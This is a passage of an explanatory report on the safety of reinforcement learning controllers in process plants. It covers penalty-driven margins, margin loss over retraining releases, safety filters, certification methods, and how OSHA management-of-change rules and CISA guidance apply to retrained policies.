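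A policy can satisfy this formula and still be dangerous. Suppose the formula limits excess pressure drop, and the allowance works out at 0.1 units per minute. A column that stays within its limit for 99 minutes and then exceeds it by 10 units for one minute meets the constraint exactly, but it may flood in that minute. Discounting can also hide slow damage. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a violation five hours from now counts about 5 percent as much as one now.

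Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, both during training and in service. Standard constrained reinforcement learning methods mainly offer limits that hold on average after training has finished.

Violations during training do no harm on a simulator, but they are real when a policy keeps learning on the plant. Most methods learn partly by trying random moves, which can break safety limits. In Braniff and Tian's reactor, the temperature had to stay below 480 K because above that a second reaction speeds up and can run away. Over 50 training episodes, a standard learning algorithm crossed the limit once from a good random starting point and nine times from a poor one.

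### How a penalty lets prices set the margin

Developers often turn limits into penalties. Bloor and colleagues warn that the right penalty size is hard to find and that penalties don't guarantee strict compliance. A small invented example shows how prices affect the margin once a limit becomes a penalty.

A policy earns 10 for each unit it moves the plant toward a limit, and pays 1,000 each time the plant crosses it. Disturbances follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy keeps a margin of m units, its expected loss in each period, compared with running exactly at the limit and never crossing it, is

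10·m + 1,000·P(disturbance > m)

At the best margin, adding a little more would cost as much as it saved. The normal curve's height at m is then 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the margin is 2.72 and the plant has 3.3 violations per 1,000 periods. If a period is a minute, the plant crosses its limit nearly five times a day.

Now the product's price rises and each unit earns 20.

| Earnings per unit | Penalty per violation | Best margin | Violations per 1,000 periods |
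|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.72 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.45 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.72 | 3.3 |
| 10, with violations capped at 1 per 1,000 | 2,970, found by the algorithm | 3.09 | 1.0 |
| 20, with violations capped at 1 per 1,000 | 5,940, found by the algorithm | 3.09 | 1.0 |

The violations more than double, though nobody has changed a limit or a penalty. An MPC controller whose target was already at the limit would keep it there after the same price rise.

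The bottom two rows show what constrained learning can add. Many of its algorithms adjust the penalty during training, raising it whenever violations exceed the cap, so the margin stays the same when prices change. That is an improvement, but the cap still applies to an average, and it treats a violation of 0.1 units like one of 5 unless the cost also measures the size of each violation.

A frozen policy trained at the old price would keep its margin of 2.72 until someone retrained it, unless prices were among its inputs. Refiners have good reason to include prices. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) describes a system that Saudi Aramco implemented on a unit separating natural gas liquids. The system learned how the trade-off between production and energy use changes with product and utility prices. If such a system enforced its limits only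 through penalties, its margins could change with prices even while its parameters stayed fixed.

### Small losses over many releases

Retraining can also use up margin in steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a policy starts with a margin of 10 units, and each release uses 10 percent of the remaining margin. Engineers compare each release with the previous one and accept any loss below 15 percent. Every release passes, but after ten releases the margin is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 units. With quarterly releases, this would take two and a half years.

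Counting violations would give little warning. With the same disturbances as before and one-minute periods, the seventh release has lost more than half the margin but crosses the limit only about once in two years. The tenth crosses it about every three days.

The engineers catch the loss much sooner if they use a fixed reference. If they apply the same 15 percent rule but compare every release with the original policy, they accept the first, at 9 units, and reject the second, at 8.1. They need to run both policies through the same simulated cases, because plant data also reflect changes in the weather and the crude. After the unit is rebuilt, they may need a new reference, and someone should sign off on that choice as a safety decision.

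These numbers are illustrative, and the losses would add up this way only if something kept pushing in the same direction. Rising prices could do that. So could choosing the most profitable of several candidate policies each time, since a candidate may look profitable because its margin is thin. Errors in learning from stored data could also do it. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain that training can greatly overestimate the value of moves missing from the data and produce a policy that favours them. If a plant has always stayed well away from a limit, those moves would include ones close to it. But retraining could also widen the margin, for example after a bad upset or an increase in the penalty.

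In the experiments closest to this question, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) kept training policies on simulated robots while conditions changed suddenly (*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*). In one test, a running robot with a speed limit lost its front or back leg and later got it back, with a change every million time steps. Violations jumped when the robot's condition changed, even if the policy had trained in the new condition before. A modified method that discourages changes to parameters that mattered earlier avoided these jumps, but none of the methods both stayed within the limits and retained what it had learned.

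A refinery could have a similar problem if it retrained a policy during months of light crude and then went back to heavy crude. But the robots faced abrupt changes, and the software received a signal when each one happened. Coke builds up in a furnace gradually, without a comparable signal.

Braniff and Tian's results are more encouraging. Alongside the standard algorithm, they trained a network that started as an exact copy of a linear MPC controller, allowing only small updates and no random moves. The reactor never crossed the 480 K limit while this policy trained. Over ten test runs, the policy's average cost fell from 94.3 to 92.2, though four runs were slightly worse. So continued training doesn't have to cause violations. But Braniff and Tian didn't report how close the reactor came to the limit, only whether it crossed, so a gradual loss of margin could have gone unnoticed.

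No published experiment appears to have tracked a plant policy's safety margin over a long series of releases. Suppliers that retrain every few months could run one by testing their archived versions on the same simulated cases.

### Enforcing limits outside the policy

Most proposed remedies add a component that sits between the policy and the plant and doesn't change when the policy does. A safety filter, for example, predicts the result of each move the policy proposes. If the move would break a limit, the filter substitutes the nearest move that wouldn't.

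With too small a penalty for pressure drop, the propane column's policy ran at a feed of 7 and a heat of 5, which gave a pressure drop of 19. A filter that enforces the limit of 10 would change this to a feed of 3.4 and a heat of 3.2. That keeps the column within its limits, but it earns 276, compared with 360 at the best permitted point, because the filter selects the nearest permitted move and ignores profit. A filter that constantly has to correct the policy is therefore also a sign that something is wrong with the policy.

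The filter's corrections are only as accurate as its model. If a unit of feed adds 2.5 to the pressure drop but the filter's model uses 2, the corrected move produces a pressure drop of 11.7. Feedback from the plant can reduce the error, as it does in MPC. With feedback added, the filter has most of the parts of an MPC controller, including a model that someone has to keep up to date.

Some methods allow for errors in the model. Bloor and colleagues review work that models the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. The policy then keeps further from a limit where the predictions are less certain. This assumes the uncertainty estimates are reliable, which is hardest to check in conditions where the plant has rarely operated.

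Durkin and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London and Shell, correct the policy's moves with a learned cost model. Before each move reaches the plant, their software changes it by a small step:

new move = proposed move − η × (slope of the predicted cost)

where η sets the size of the step. They force the cost model to be bowl-shaped with respect to the move, so that going downhill always leads toward a single lowest point. An ordinary neural network predicted the costs more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but it gave less reliable directions. For the coolant temperature, the two models often recommended opposite changes.

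Researchers tested the correction on a simulated polymer reactor. The training data came from 100 runs of simple controllers in each of three scenarios, and each policy was scored from 0 (the worst of those runs) to 100 (the best). For a policy that merely imitated the data, the correction raised the average score from 39.5 to 71.3. For a much better policy, it made almost no difference to the average (92.3 against 92.0) but raised the worst startup score from 72.7 to 81.1.

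This correction can stay fixed while the policy retrains, which makes it attractive as a safeguard. But the predicted cost in the tests was the distance from the setpoints, and the software had no explicit limit to enforce. Pulling the reactor toward its setpoints was safe because people had chosen 350 and 355 K, below the temperature of about 365 K at which the reaction runs away. The same correction wouldn't protect a plant whose optimizer chose an unsafe setpoint. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the cost could include limit violations, but the protection would then depend on data from near or beyond the limits, which a well-run plant rarely produces.

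Keeping MPC beneath the policy, as in Imubit's preferred arrangement, avoids some of these difficulties. Limits, ranking and operators' changes still work as before, whatever happens to the policy. This arrangement assumes that the MPC model is roughly right where the policy runs the plant. That may be less true than it used to be, because a policy that finds profitable new operating points may move the plant away from the conditions in which engineers tested the model. Constant conflicts between the two layers could also cause the instability that Cutler and his colleagues saw between RTO and MPC.

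What the policy is allowed to change also matters. Bloor and colleagues describe one design in which a policy sets schedules for an MPC layer that enforces the limits, and another in which reinforcement learning keeps updating the parameters of the MPC model itself. In the second design, retraining changes the safeguard, so a wrong update could make MPC predict that a dangerous move is safe.

Another approach is to give the policy less to decide. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, tested this in a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. Experts already run such reactors by a recipe, for example "raise the feed at this rate until the total mass reaches this value". Brandner and Lucia kept the recipe's structure and let the policy choose only its 14 numbers, such as feed rates, temperature setpoints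 and the settings of the basic control loops.

Of the 288 policies trained for comparison to control the reactor directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches. Only two of those 58 broke limits in fewer than 5 percent of the recorded states, and the better one did so in 1.54 percent. The recipe-based policies broke no limits and finished each batch more than an hour sooner, on average, than a recipe tuned by hand.

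An engineer can read 14 numbers and compare them with last quarter's, so this method restores much of the old model review. It still needs a detailed simulator for training, and it assumes that experts know a range of values in which the recipe is safe. The tests were on batches, whereas a catalytic cracker runs continuously for years. A policy for a cracker could similarly choose a few MPC targets or limits within ranges that engineers had approved.

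### Certifying a release

Another option is to test each policy before it runs the plant. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding whether to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge.

The procedure begins with a written "deployment contract" that lists the conditions the policy must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. The software runs the policy in a simulator and concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, since those affect the decision most. A second model uses the results to estimate how often the policy will fail under the contract. The procedure then adds a safety allowance, based on how much that model underestimated the risk of 500 other policies, and approves the policy only if the estimate plus the allowance is at most 5 percent.

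Jang and colleagues tested this procedure on simulations of a paper machine and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. Of the policies it approved, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6 percent of policies and needed about 152 simulated runs for each.

These are good results for a screening test, but a policy counted as safe if it failed in no more than 5 percent of the simulated conditions. That failure rate would be far too high for conditions that could burst a furnace tube, so a refinery would still need trips and relief valves.

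The test also becomes less reliable when the contract is wrong. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2 percent when the contract and the actual conditions differed by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 percent to 9.2 percent. Jang and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the simulator, and recommend first running a new policy in shadow mode, where it calculates moves but doesn't make them.

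Retraining also weakens the guarantee, which assumes that the new policy was drawn at random from the same pool as the 500 used for calibration. Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training and selective choice of policies among the violations of this assumption. A refinery's tenth release, trained on data from the ninth and chosen because it earned more than the other candidates, violates it in both ways.

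Even if the assumption held, the cumulative risk would grow with each release. If each approved release had an independent 4.4 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe release in ten would be 36 percent. Retraining less often would lower that risk, but the refinery would run an older policy for longer.

### Does each retraining need approval?

US process-safety law already requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures (the rule is reproduced in *Management of Change*, part of a Department of Energy handbook). It exempts a "replacement in kind", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.119* defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

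In its non-binding guidance on the rule, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, counts "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as equipment changes. It says employers should review changes before making them. On a plain reading, a new set of policy parameters is a program revision, so each release needs a review.

A supplier could argue that a retrained policy is a replacement in kind, but the strength of that argument depends on the design specification. If the specification lists only the policy's inputs, outputs and MV ranges, almost any retrained version satisfies it. If it also requires the policy to keep the tube at least 15 degrees below its standard window in 200 simulated cases, the supplier has to run those cases before calling the new version equivalent. A refinery could therefore put the fixed reference from the release example into the specification.

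Without the software provision, the rule might not cover a loss of margin. OSHA says operators need flexibility within the established operating limits and that only operation outside them requires a formal change review. A new policy that raises a tube's temperature from 595 to 608 °C stays within the limits, so the increase alone wouldn't trigger a review.

The review workload depends on how often the policy changes. OSHA allows a checklist, reviewed by an authorized person, for minor changes with well-understood effects, and suggests a hazard evaluation for complex changes. A refinery with ten policies and quarterly releases would have 40 reviews a year, which seems manageable, but one policy that updated itself hourly would need 8,760. For that policy, the refinery would have to approve the updating method once, as it in effect does with real-time optimization (RTO), and rely on limits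 outside the policy to contain the results. OSHA's rule and guidance don't settle whether that would be enough for a neural network.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from six other countries. "Operational technology" means the systems that control physical equipment. CISA warns that models can become less accurate as a process changes, and that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

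Several of CISA's recommendations match older refinery practice. It advises operators to test AI away from the live plant first, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so. Where AI is "actively updating control logic", it recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or other points where a person can step in. It also advises maintaining a "known good state" so that operators can tell when to restore a system from backup. For a policy, that could mean an archived version with its test results, which would also serve as the fixed reference.

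CISA also advises operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to make them more precise. It recommends validating models in simulation before deployment, but it doesn't say that each retrained model needs a new approval or that engineers should compare it with an old version. A refinery could follow this advice and still compare each release only with the one before it.

### How different is a frozen policy from MPC?

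An engineer might reply that most of these worries disappear if the refinery freezes the policy and puts it inside fixed limits. Braniff and Tian's network supports this argument. For a linear plant model, engineers can solve the MPC problem in advance for every state the controller might meet. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own simple formula:

move = K × state + r

Braniff and Tian's reactor needed seven regions. They showed how to build a neural network that gives exactly the same moves as the MPC formulas, so before any training it is the same controller in another form. Writing a controller as a neural network therefore doesn't by itself make it dangerous.

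Large MPC controllers aren't transparent in practice either. Operators of a controller with 30 manipulated variables and 63 controlled variables often can't explain its moves, and they manage partly by learning how it usually behaves. They can learn a policy's behavior the same way if it stays fixed for a year. MPC is also an imperfect standard of safety. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, 18.7 percent of ordinary MPC controllers counted as unsafe, compared with 4.4 percent of certified policies by the same measure.

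The reply is right about a policy that sends targets to an MPC layer, with the usual alarms and trips below it. It is weaker for a policy that moves valves directly, because fixed MV ranges alone don't keep a pressure drop or a tube temperature within limits. Braniff and Tian's network began with limits that someone had entered in an MPC problem, but a policy trained only on rewards and penalties may never have had such limits. A frozen network can also go out of date, like any other model. If corrosion lowers a tube's safe temperature, an engineer can change an MPC limit in seconds, but a network with the old limit built in has to be rebuilt or retrained.

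Braniff and Tian's network stops being a copy of the MPC controller once it is trained further. They expect small updates to improve it on average, but they call this heuristic confidence, not a guarantee. Engineers can freeze the retrained network, test it again and treat it as a new controller, but if it keeps learning on the plant, the version running the plant is no longer the one they tested.
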